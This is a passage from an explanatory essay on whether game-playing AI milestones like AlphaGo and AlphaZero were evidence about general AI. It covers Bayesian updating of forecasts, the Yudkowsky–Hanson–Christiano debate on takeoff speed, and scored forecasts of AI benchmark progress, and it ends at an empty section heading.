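2. A search explores possible continuations, favouring moves that look good to the network and that it has not yet explored much. This produces an improved set of move probabilities, **π**.
3. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way, and the rules determine the actual result, *z*.
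4. Training adjusts the network to bring *v* closer to *z* and **p** closer to **π**. It does so by reducing (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme settings in the network.

A better network improves the search, which then gives the network better moves to imitate. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The loop isn't specific to Go, but it needs rules that a computer can apply and a clear result at the end.

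To adapt AlphaGo Zero to chess, the team mostly had to remove features specific to Go. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives an equivalent position, so AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. That doesn't work in chess, where pawns move only forwards. AlphaGo Zero had also estimated the chance of winning, but chess games can be drawn, so its successor, AlphaZero, estimates the expected result instead. The team still had to describe each game's board and moves to the program, and to adjust the amount of random exploration to the number of legal moves. It kept the other settings the same for all the games.

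AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and drew the other 72. This is strong evidence that the training method is general within board games of this kind, but not that a trained program is general. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi can't play Go well.

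AlphaZero is also relevant to Simon's explanation of his mistake. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, so it won with a search much closer to the selective kind Simon had expected. But it was still as narrow as Deep Blue, so McDermott was right to treat breadth, rather than brute force, as the issue.

### From board games to mathematics and science

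Hassabis argues in his March 2026 retrospective that AlphaGo showed the technology was ready for scientific problems. How well the later systems support his claim depends on how much of AlphaGo or AlphaZero they used.

| System | Task | Reused | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Predicting protein structures | Neural networks, but no self-play | Training on structures found by experiment |
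| AlphaTensor | Faster matrix multiplication | AlphaZero's learning method | A way to express the problem as a game |
| AlphaProof | Proving theorems | AlphaZero's search and learning loop | Language-model training, a proof checker, millions of problems |
| AlphaEvolve | Finding better algorithms | The general idea of searching and scoring | Language models that write code |

AlphaTensor is the closest to a board game. Multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is a basic operation in most computing, and a method that needs fewer multiplications is faster. Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, turned the search for such methods into a single-player game. People, not AlphaTensor, had to see that the problem could take this form.

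AlphaProof had to change more. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that checks every step. Each step in a proof replaces a move on the board, and Lean does the job of the rules. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain why that was not enough:

- Every game of chess starts from the same position, so self-play can reach all the others. Mathematics has no such starting point. The team used a language model to turn about a million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones.
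- A proof can split into parts that must all succeed, so the search had to keep track of them together. The program scores such a position by its longest remaining part.
- A proof step is a piece of text, so nobody can list all the legal moves. The program samples likely ones instead.
- AlphaZero started with random play. AlphaProof's network first trained on about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) of code and mathematics, and then on about 300,000 examples of steps from human proofs.

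The last change matters most for judging how general AlphaZero's method is. AlphaZero's most striking feature, that it needed no human examples, did not carry over to mathematics. But the reused parts accounted for much of AlphaProof's success. AlphaProof kept improving on unseen problems as it learned from its own attempts, and ended far ahead of the network trained only on human material. For the hardest problems, it also trained on variations it generated of each problem, which raised its success rate on two sets of competition problems by another 15 percentage points.

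At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored at the level of a silver medallist, though it needed days of computation.

AlphaFold is the most important scientific result Hassabis describes, but it is weaker evidence for his account. In his essay, he identifies no part of AlphaGo that AlphaFold reused. AlphaGo may have given DeepMind the confidence and the money to try protein folding, but that would not show that its method was general. He is also vague about how Gemini, Google's general model, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, crediting "an approach inspired by AlphaGo".

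Hassabis doesn't claim that any of these programs had general ability. He calls the scientific models "highly specialized" and expects that general AI will need to combine Gemini's models of the world, AlphaGo's search and planning, and specialised tools.

Mitchell had objected to DeepMind's earlier claims about AlphaGo on other grounds. Its researchers had called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and she asked for whom it was challenging. She cited the psychologist Gary Marcus, who pointed out that charades is easy for people but requires acting, language and an understanding of other minds, which were then far beyond any AI system. Her objection also applies to the retrospective, because a list of successes at tasks that suited the method can't show how well it would do at other kinds of task.

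### Language models and the return of reinforcement learning

The language models behind most of the progress since 2020 learned mainly by predicting text that people had written, and didn't come from game-playing programs. This is a serious problem for any account in which AlphaGo led steadily towards general AI. Silver, who led AlphaGo's development, and Sutton write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that agents trained in simulations never progressed from closed problems, with precisely defined rewards, to open-ended reality. Researchers then largely abandoned the approach for language models, where a single system could write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents.

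Developers still used reinforcement learning to make language models give answers that people rated highly. But Silver and Sutton argue that this left out much of what had made the game programs strong. If the reward is a person's opinion of an answer, the system can't discover a better strategy that the person fails to appreciate. AlphaZero could, because its reward came from winning, and the new strategies it found in chess and Go changed how people play.

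More recently, developers have returned to rewards that don't depend on a person's opinion. Silver and Sutton's examples are AlphaProof and DeepSeek's R1, a language model that learned to solve problems by trial and error after training on human text. R1 took much less from AlphaZero's method than AlphaProof did, since it had no tree search. Learning by trial and error is also much older than AlphaGo. Sutton published one of its central techniques in 1988, and a backgammon program used it successfully in the early 1990s. The return of reinforcement learning therefore supports the claim that methods tested on games can be useful elsewhere, but AlphaGo deserves only part of the credit.

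Silver and Sutton predict that agents will become superhuman in many fields by learning from long streams of real-world experience. They suggest rewards based on measurements such as exam results, heart rate or carbon dioxide levels. Their prediction depends largely on whether such measurements can guide learning in open-ended work as well as winning does in Go.

The blogger Gerard Sans thinks the prediction is badly overextended. In *Entry #3*, he accuses the paper of dismissing profound challenges and using speculative language that makes AI systems sound human. His complaint about language resembles Mitchell's, and it is fair when applied to the larger prediction, because success at mathematics and code doesn't show that the method will work where answers are hard to check. It is less convincing against the more modest claim that reinforcement learning would become important again, which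 was already happening when the paper appeared. A year later, Hassabis wrote that the latest Gemini models used some of the techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). This shows he and his investors take the prediction seriously, but it is not evidence that it is right.

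### Whether a win shows that the field is moving fast

After Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, McDermott told his introductory AI class that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players. Deep Blue won the next year. McDermott wrote that chess programs had improved through many small changes, with no big breakthroughs on the horizon, and he did not conclude that AI had suddenly sped up.

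Chess programs' ratings had risen steadily before Deep Blue's victory, so anyone who had followed them learned very little from the win about the pace of progress. A steadily improving program will keep losing to the champion until the year it wins, so the win can surprise people even if the rate of progress hasn't changed.

AlphaGo's victory is harder to judge. In a statement accompanying Hassabis's essay, Lee Sedol says the match showed that the AI era was not "some distant, vague future". He was right that rapid change was coming, but most of it came from language models, which owed little to AlphaGo. It therefore isn't obvious how a Go match could have been evidence of that change.

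AlphaGo's victory and the decade's other advances in AI probably had common causes. Mitchell attributes the progress in game playing, speech recognition, translation and chatbots to deep neural networks, which became practical because of huge datasets, fast parallel chips and better training methods. AlphaGo's victory was evidence that this combination was working unusually well. A victory can therefore be evidence that general AI is closer without being a step towards it. But progress in image recognition had provided the same evidence since about 2012, so people who had followed that work had less to learn from AlphaGo.

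### Which extrapolations held up

The worst failures came from assuming that only a generally intelligent program could master a hard game. Deep Blue disproved this for chess, and AlphaGo for Go. The reverse assumption, that a generally able system will be good at games, has also been unreliable. The older general models in the *AI GameStore* tests could discuss poetry and write software, but they scored far below the median person.

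Early researchers hoped to find principles in a game and apply them elsewhere, and that hope has held up better than it seemed to in 1997. Deep Blue's method of winning didn't carry over to other problems, but chess itself wasn't the obstacle, since AlphaZero learned chess with the same loop that later helped AlphaProof prove theorems. Even so, the principles that carried over were not the core of human intellect, because AlphaProof also needed a large amount of human text.

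The claim that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence also turned out partly right, although Mitchell had good reason to distrust the inference behind it. Hassabis's belief in 2016 that AlphaGo's technology was ready for science was partly right too. Critics at the time could easily show that AlphaGo could only play Go, but they could tell little from this about whether its method would work on other problems. The method did not produce new algorithms until 2022 or reach medal standard in mathematics until 2024.

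## Calculating how far one milestone should move a forecast

People who agree that AlphaGo's win was evidence about general AI can still disagree about how far it should have moved their forecasts. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, answers this for anyone who can estimate how likely the win was if general AI was near, and how likely if it was not. The simplest version uses *odds*, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

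new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives general AI a 20% chance of arriving within fifteen years, and then a program reaches a game milestone.

1. A 20% chance means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.
2. The forecaster thinks the milestone had a 10% chance of falling this year if general AI is less than fifteen years away, and a 5% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 2.
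3. The new odds are 0.25 × 2 = 0.5.
4. Odds of 0.5 mean a chance of 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

The forecaster then learns that the developer spent far more than anyone had before. With that much money, the milestone might have had a 60% chance if general AI is near and a 50% chance if it isn't. The ratio is now only 1.2, the new odds are 0.3, and the belief rises from 20% to 23% instead of 33%. Most of the increase has gone, because the money explains the win almost equally well in both cases. (This assumes that the developer was equally likely to spend the money either way. If companies spend more when general AI is near, the spending is evidence too.)

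The likelihoods are guesses, so the answer is rough. But guessing both makes the forecaster consider how likely the win would have been if general AI were still a long way off, which is easy to forget in the excitement after a match.

### Surprise and relevance

An event with a low overall probability is surprising, but it should change a forecast only if its probability differs depending on whether general AI is near or far. David Levy had not allowed for Demis Hassabis deciding to work on Go. If that decision had a 1% chance in any given year in either case, it would be very surprising, but its likelihood ratio would be 1. A forecaster who had given a 20% probability to general AI being near should therefore stay at 20%.

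How surprising a milestone is limits how far it can raise a forecast. The forecaster's new probability can't exceed the old one divided by the probability they had given the milestone. For example, a forecaster might have agreed with the public prediction sites that AlphaGo had a 65% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and given general AI a 20% chance of arriving within fifteen years. AlphaGo's win could have raised that 20% to at most 0.20/0.65, or 31%, and only if a win would have been certain with general AI that near.

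DeepMind's announcement in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui was bigger news than AlphaGo's later match against Lee Sedol. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky, three researchers who work on risks from AI, discussed the episode online in 2021. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that most of his surprise had come from the announcement and relatively little from the match.

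The experts' surprise is even weaker evidence. Brundage argued that their surprise should have been expected, because experts' intuitive forecasts about AI were already known to be unreliable. If experts misjudge dates whether general AI is near or far, their surprise has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### Counting the years when nothing happens

If a milestone's arrival would make general AI seem nearer, each year without it should make general AI seem a little further away. Suppose the milestone has a 40% chance of arriving each year if general AI will come by a certain date, and a 20% chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio for an arrival is 2, as before. For a year without one, it is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, which lowers a 20% probability of general AI by that date to 16%.

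After three such years the belief is below 10%. If the milestone arrives in the fourth year, the belief rises to 17%, still lower than where it started. A forecaster who noticed only the arrival would put it at 33%.

Someone who moved their forecast for general AI earlier because of AlphaGo should have moved it slightly later when AlphaStar fell short of the best StarCraft players. The unmet Angry Birds milestone should count for much less, because without a serious attempt it would probably stay unmet whether general AI is near or far.

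It helps to write down what each possible result would imply before the result is known. Just before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, Brundage wrote that a win should raise confidence that AlphaGo's kind of learning would keep improving with more hardware, and that a loss might mean this approach was less suited to some kinds of thinking. He had extrapolated DeepMind's hardware test results from two seconds a move to about five minutes and found that the extra thinking time alone might bring AlphaGo close to Lee's level, so by his own calculation a win would not be very surprising.

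### Counting a common cause once

ChatGPT met five of the milestones in the 2022 survey. If each had a likelihood ratio of 2, multiplying the ratios would give 2⁵ = 32 and raise a 20% probability to 89%. But one system met all five, so they were not independent pieces of evidence.

The correct ratio for each later milestone uses its probability *given that the earlier ones have been met*. Once a chatbot has met the first, the other four might each have a 95% chance of being met if general AI is near and 90% if it isn't. Each of those four ratios is only about 1.06, so meeting all five milestones raises the belief that general AI is near to 38%.

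AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also had much in common, including their developer, their hardware and most of their method. AlphaGo Zero showed that the method no longer needed human games. A forecaster who had already adjusted for AlphaGo should have adjusted further only for that result.

### Widening the range before moving the middle

Some surprises are mainly evidence about the forecaster. Suppose someone expects general AI in 24 years and is 80% sure it will take between half and double that, or 12 to 48 years. The forecaster then checks some old predictions and finds that errors of a factor of three were as common as errors of a factor of two should have been, with early and late errors in balance.

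The range should widen to between 8 and 72 years, but the middle should stay at 24. Moving the middle would require errors that were mostly in one direction. If the forecaster's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, widening the range alone raises the chance of general AI within fifteen years from 19% to 29%, and the chance of waiting more than forty years from 17% to 28%.

Yudkowsky's account of the Lee Sedol match is an example of this kind of widening. He recalled in the 2021 conversation that skilled forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance, and that he had bet along with them. As the match approached, he suggested that a friend buy out of a bet about it. He had not become confident that AlphaGo would win, but he no longer trusted the forecasters to know more than he did. (His figure is far below the 65% on the public sites. He may have been remembering a smaller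 group.)

### Yudkowsky's argument from AlphaGo

In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how AI would develop. Scott Alexander describes their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected gradual change over decades, like the Industrial Revolution, as many people improved many technologies. Yudkowsky thought AI might go from roughly human ability to vastly more within a few hours or a few years, which they both called *foom*.

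During the Lee Sedol match, Yudkowsky (2016) argued in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that events had matched his side of the debate, because one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else. As far as he knew, it had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and it had used few of the refinements in the best existing programs. After AlphaGo lost the fourth game, he added that the stage at which a machine is partly superhuman but still has exploitable flaws might last longer than he had thought.

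AlphaGo Zero gave Yudkowsky a stronger case. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out that it used one neural network where AlphaGo had used two, ran on four specialised chips and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing itself. It learned without the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to hold that the need for such accumulated knowledge, and for specialised parts from many companies, would prevent rapid gains.

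Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come when AI began to improve itself. In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human, without any self-improvement. He accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system. But the program learned in three days what had taken people centuries to learn from the same rules.

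He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against it. That doesn't invalidate the argument, because an event that is unlikely on both views can still favour the one on which it is much more likely.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that the dispute was about whether one small project could outdo the rest of the world across a range of tasks as wide as the whole economy. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another of the many simple, general tools programmers already had that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. He expected researchers to find more and doubted that AlphaGo Zero was anywhere near the last one they would need.

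He reasoned from ordinary software, where programmers solve most problems with complicated combinations of tools, even when the tools are good, and managing that complexity is usually the main difficulty. He thought the best evidence about broad systems would be how complex those systems are, and that one capable system relying on one simple tool was little evidence either way.

This is a claim that the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it is persuasive about Go alone. Before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage had similarly distinguished general methods for building narrow systems from general methods for building general ones. But Hanson's reply makes it hard to see which narrow success could ever count against him, though he did name some evidence that would. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists big single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and important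 differences in design between human brains and those of other primates. He had also asked for a dataset of software projects, to check whether AI innovations were unusually large and general compared with others.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took over the case for gradual change. In the 2021 conversation he did the sums for Go:

- Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and had reached about amateur 4-dan or 5-dan in 2012.
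- The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger, about four years later. More computing power during play explained one of those stones.
- That version was within one or two stones of the best people, and more hardware could supply much of the rest.

He concluded that beating the best human was "really just not a big discontinuity". He said that a bad forecast DeepMind had found for its publicity should not have changed Yudkowsky's view so much.

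Christiano found AlphaZero, his loose name for the later Go systems, harder to explain than the first AlphaGo. DeepMind's ratings put it about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware and some more because self-play exaggerates rating differences, but his final best guess was still about ten years. His figures therefore suggest that the later systems were remarkable even though the first AlphaGo was not.

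He thought the jump happened because few people had worked on Go, and that big jumps mostly happen in such neglected areas. Researchers were already putting a lot of effort into general AI, so he expected its progress to be smoother.

Yudkowsky suspected hindsight, arguing that anyone can look back and find a measure on which progress was smooth. He didn't remember researchers announcing a year beforehand that they were about to beat the professionals. Christiano answered that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014. That is good evidence that the graph wasn't chosen in hindsight, but the graph didn't forecast a date, and the handicap results and server ranks available at the time supported dates from 2015 to 2025 for beating the professionals.

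Christiano's best objection was to ask, if AlphaGo Zero was Bayesian evidence, "for what over what"? Yudkowsky said that some trends would break, but he often declined to say what else his view implied about the next few years. If a view allows trends either to hold or to break, a break in one of them adds little support for it.

Both men also chose their games. Alexander lists AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's favourite comparisons, and the steady improvement of chess programs among Christiano's.

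### The likelihoods behind the dispute

None of the three gave likelihoods for AlphaGo Zero, so the numbers below only illustrate their arguments. The evidence is that one company's simple program taught itself superhuman Go within about two years of the first computer win against a professional. The hypothesis is that one project could suddenly pull far ahead in general AI. Each row starts with a 20% probability for this hypothesis.

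| | Chance of the evidence if one project can pull ahead | Chance if progress will be gradual and shared | Likelihood ratio | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 12% | 4% | 3 | 43% |
| Hanson | 30% | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| Christiano | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |

The main disagreement is over the second column of percentages. Yudkowsky thinks a world of gradual, shared progress would seldom produce such a program. Hanson thinks it would produce powerful narrow tools all the time, and Christiano thinks it would produce jumps in neglected areas.

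This hypothesis is about how suddenly general AI will arrive, not when, since a sudden jump could happen in 2030 or in 2090. Suppose the chance of general AI within fifteen years is 30% if one project can suddenly pull ahead and 17.5% if it can't. If the probability of a sudden jump is 20%, the overall chance is 20%. Raising that probability to 43%, as in Yudkowsky's row, raises the overall chance only to about 23%.

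Yudkowsky also argued more directly about timing. When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, he called it a sign that the remaining time might be short, and said that Deep Blue's win had not been such a sign. He took the win over Fan Hui to mean that existing neural networks had begun to capture something basic about how human intelligence generalises.

### What later progress suggests

In his 2017 post, Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's side might have to fall back on the assumption that AI could not quickly absorb the knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. He suggested watching for evidence against it. That evidence came within a few years, when single language models learned from human text to do many kinds of work. This counts heavily against Hanson's expectation that broad ability would need many separately developed parts. His estimate that human-level AI might take centuries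 at past rates of progress now looks far too long.

But Hanson was right that AlphaGo Zero was not the crucial tool. Human knowledge also turned out to matter more than AlphaGo Zero's success at Go suggested.

Yudkowsky's scenario of one company leaving the others behind has not happened so far. Several companies have general models of similar strength, which fits Christiano's view that large, well-funded industries rarely produce such a lead. Christiano's expectation of predictable progress has been less accurate, since METR's time horizons now double about twice as fast as in early 2025. But he also expected progress to speed up once AI did much of the research, so the acceleration alone doesn't favour Yudkowsky's view.

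Yudkowsky made one general prediction in 2021, that AI would cross the range of human ability faster in each new field, as he thought it had in Go compared with chess. Grace's estimate for Go fits this prediction, since chess took longer. But checkers does not fit, because programs mastered it before chess or Go and crossed the human range about as fast as they did in Go.

Christiano's central prediction is still untested. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and neither has happened. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky found a disagreement that could be settled sooner, about the International Mathematical Olympiad, and bet on it.

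### Forecasts that changed after the match

Few records show anyone changing their predicted date for general AI because of AlphaGo. The clearest is *2017 Updates and Strategy*, in which MIRI reported that its research staff had, on average, moderately raised the probability they gave to general AI before 2035. The staff did not agree on a timeline, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that general AI would arrive after 2035.

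MIRI changed its mind because of AlphaGo's relevance to other fields, rather than because the result was a surprise. Its staff were impressed by how few obstacles existing techniques had met when scaled up to professional Go, which suggested that matching people in other fields would take fewer new ideas. They did not treat AlphaGo as a large conceptual advance. MIRI is only one organisation, however, and Yudkowsky co-founded it, so its change of mind isn't independent support for his reading.

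The surveys of machine-learning researchers can't show how the Lee Sedol match affected forecasts, because the first survey took place after it. The researchers' forecast date for machines doing every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which appeared in between, seem to have had little effect. The forecast moved another 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT.

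## Comparing games with benchmarks and competitions

Researchers changed their forecast date for general AI much more after ChatGPT than after AlphaGo Zero. Developers mostly test language models on benchmarks and competitions, so past forecasts about those may be a better guide to the next few years than past forecasts about chess and Go. Anyone correcting a forecast for past errors has to choose a *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate what will happen in a new one.

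A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. A *competition* sets new problems for human entrants, and an AI system attempts the same ones. The table compares both with games.

| | Games | Benchmarks | Competitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Beat the champion | A score, but nobody agrees which score matters | A medal or first place, on problems that vary in difficulty |
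| Human yardstick | The best player, often with a rating | Students, experts or the public, depending on the test | The other entrants |
| Novelty of problems | Same rules, new positions | Same problems for every model | New problems each time |
| Risk of training to the test | Developers always train on the game | High | Lower, though old problems are good practice |
| Scored forecasts | A few dozen, mostly chess and Go | Dozens, mostly since 2019 | A handful |

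The human baseline is the weakest part of many benchmarks. MATH, for example, consists of problems from American school competitions. Its creators tested computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%, according to the AI blog Planned Obsolescence. A forecast that machines will reach "human level" on MATH could therefore come true at almost any score in that range.

Training to the test is more of a problem for benchmarks than for games. AlphaZero practised the same game it was going to play, which was considered fair. On a benchmark, developers can raise a system's score without making it much better at the work the benchmark is supposed to measure. Forecasting a benchmark score therefore partly means forecasting how much attention developers will give that benchmark.

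### The 2019 tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the prediction site Metaculus, with prize money for accurate forecasts. The forecasts covered periods from six months to more than six years. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 questions that had a clear answer by June 2023.

The forecasts had no detectable bias overall, but only because errors on different kinds of question cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing hardware and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, but that error could be due to chance.

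The benchmark questions are the most similar to game milestones. Prieto doubts that some of the other questions measured AI progress at all, since the hardware questions included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions resolved before ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released, or very soon after, so they cover little of the period of fastest progress.

The forecasts were only a little better than chance. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread the probability evenly over the possible range. Such a forecast gets a log score of zero, while these averaged 0.70 and forecasts on all the site's numerical questions averaged 2.17. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead, and having more forecasters didn't help. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually wrong by a wide margin.

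Top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts also showed no overall bias on a smaller set of 34 resolved questions from late 2019 and early 2020. The set was too small to score benchmarks separately.

### From large misses to small ones

In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, predicted the best scores as of June 2022. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, they expected a rise from 44% to 57%, but the result was 68%. For MATH, they expected a rise from about 7% to 13%, but the result was 50%. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was lower than theirs.

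Benchmark forecasts give a score for a set date, whereas game forecasts usually give a date. We can compare the two if we assume that scores rise at a steady pace. MMLU scores rose by 24 points in about a year, while forecasters had predicted 13. On that assumption, scores would have risen 13 points in 13/24 of the time, so the error ratio is about 0.5, meaning the forecast was too late.

Epoch AI scored a newer set of forecasts in a review written with the AI Futures Project and the AI Digest. Around the start of 2025, 421 people had predicted the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of the year. Three mainly tested programming: RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems), SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) and Cybench (computer security). OSWorld tested simple computer use, and FrontierMath tested very hard mathematics.

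| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2021–22 | 44% | 57% | 68% | 0.5 |
| MATH, 2021–22 | 7% | 13% | 50% | 0.1 |
| RE-Bench, 2025 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025 | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 |
| Cybench, 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

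The 2025 forecasts were much better than those from 2021, perhaps because of who took part. Most were readers of the AI Digest, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even this unusually bullish group underestimated progress on two of the five benchmarks and overestimated it on only one.

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They had argued that developers optimised their models for it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were right and found it slightly puzzling that the score stopped near 81%. Models had together solved 87% of the problems, so flawed problems don't explain it. The error ratio exaggerates the miss because some respondents started from an outdated score of 55%. Measured from that score, the ratio is 1.3.

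On Cybench, some forecasters relied on a feeling that the test was hard instead of using the trend. Others expected developers to withhold high scores because they might suggest that a model was dangerous.

The group's revenue forecast was worse than most of its benchmark forecasts. The group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue of $16 billion, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey had supplied an old starting figure, but tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion.

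Forecasters first greatly underestimated progress on MATH, then slightly overestimated it. Steinhardt made new predictions in 2022, and the result a year later fell at the 41st percentile, slightly below his median estimate. The median forecast in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was also too high, at 76.3% against a result of 69.6%. Forecasters seem to have overcorrected slightly after a large surprise, as the Turing centenary audience may have done after hearing about chess.

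### Superforecasters and experts

For its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and experts. So far, 38 of the questions have answers. On four measures of AI progress, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters gave them 9.7%, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

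| Measure | Experts' probability for the outcome | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A low probability for one outcome isn't necessarily a mistake, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100%. But the actual scores on all three benchmarks were well above what both groups expected, so these were late errors.

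The experts' advantage was specific to AI. Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend, and their combined forecasts didn't clearly beat it either. But many of the questions were about things that change slowly, so this result doesn't establish that the same formula would have predicted progress on MATH.

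### Whether accuracy on benchmarks identifies the best forecasters of general AI

Epoch AI compared forecasters' accuracy with their dates for general AI, in an analysis similar to one the 2019 survey team planned. People who expected general AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores for 2025 than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected it later did slightly better, by a margin that could easily be luck.

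Someone's success at forecasting benchmarks in 2025 is therefore no reason to prefer their date for general AI. Two people can also agree about benchmark scores and disagree about general AI because only one of them thinks the scores measure progress towards it. In the 2022 tournament, too, there was almost no correlation between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

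### The Olympiad bet

After their argument about AlphaGo, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky still disagreed publicly about whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at more than 16%, according to Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had performed at gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. According to the statement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Christiano and Yudkowsky had left some doubt about the exact deadline. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, Christiano explained in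 the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had meant an AI built before that year's contest. He later confirmed that the answer to the market's question was yes.

Both Yudkowsky and Christiano were too pessimistic, but Yudkowsky less so. He had given a gold twice the probability that Christiano had, so Christiano agreed in advance that a gold would earn Yudkowsky "1 bit of epistemic credit", or a likelihood ratio of 2. Without a gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% probability of that outcome was close to Yudkowsky's 84%.

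Other people gave higher odds at the time. A reader of Christiano's post set up the Manifold market, and another reader bet it down from 58% to 40%, still more than twice Yudkowsky's figure. A new market with few traders is weak evidence of what people believed, but Christiano himself expected most AI academics to agree with him and was uneasy that people who worked in deep learning might not.

Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds, from 1/3 to 2/3, so he must have thought a gold was twice as likely if transformative AI was coming by then as if it wasn't. Since his overall probability of a gold was 8%, he would have put it at about 13% in the first case and 6% in the second.

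Few forecasters have stated a planned update this clearly, but someone following the results should have made most of it before the July announcement. Epoch AI argued that the 2025 medal revealed little, because models could already solve easy and medium problems at this level. Two months earlier, Google had announced that a model had solved a medium-hard problem from the American olympiad.

Christiano did better on a harder version of the bet, where he gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem under the same conditions. The 2025 models failed on that year's hardest problem, and AlphaProof took far longer than the contest allows to solve the hardest one in 2024. Christiano had noticed that a medal can depend on luck, since solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough, and some years have several problems that suit a machine.

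He didn't think the bet tested trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend to extrapolate. Competitions generally have this weakness as a reference class. They give a clear result, but there are no earlier results to extrapolate from until systems begin to enter.

### AtCoder

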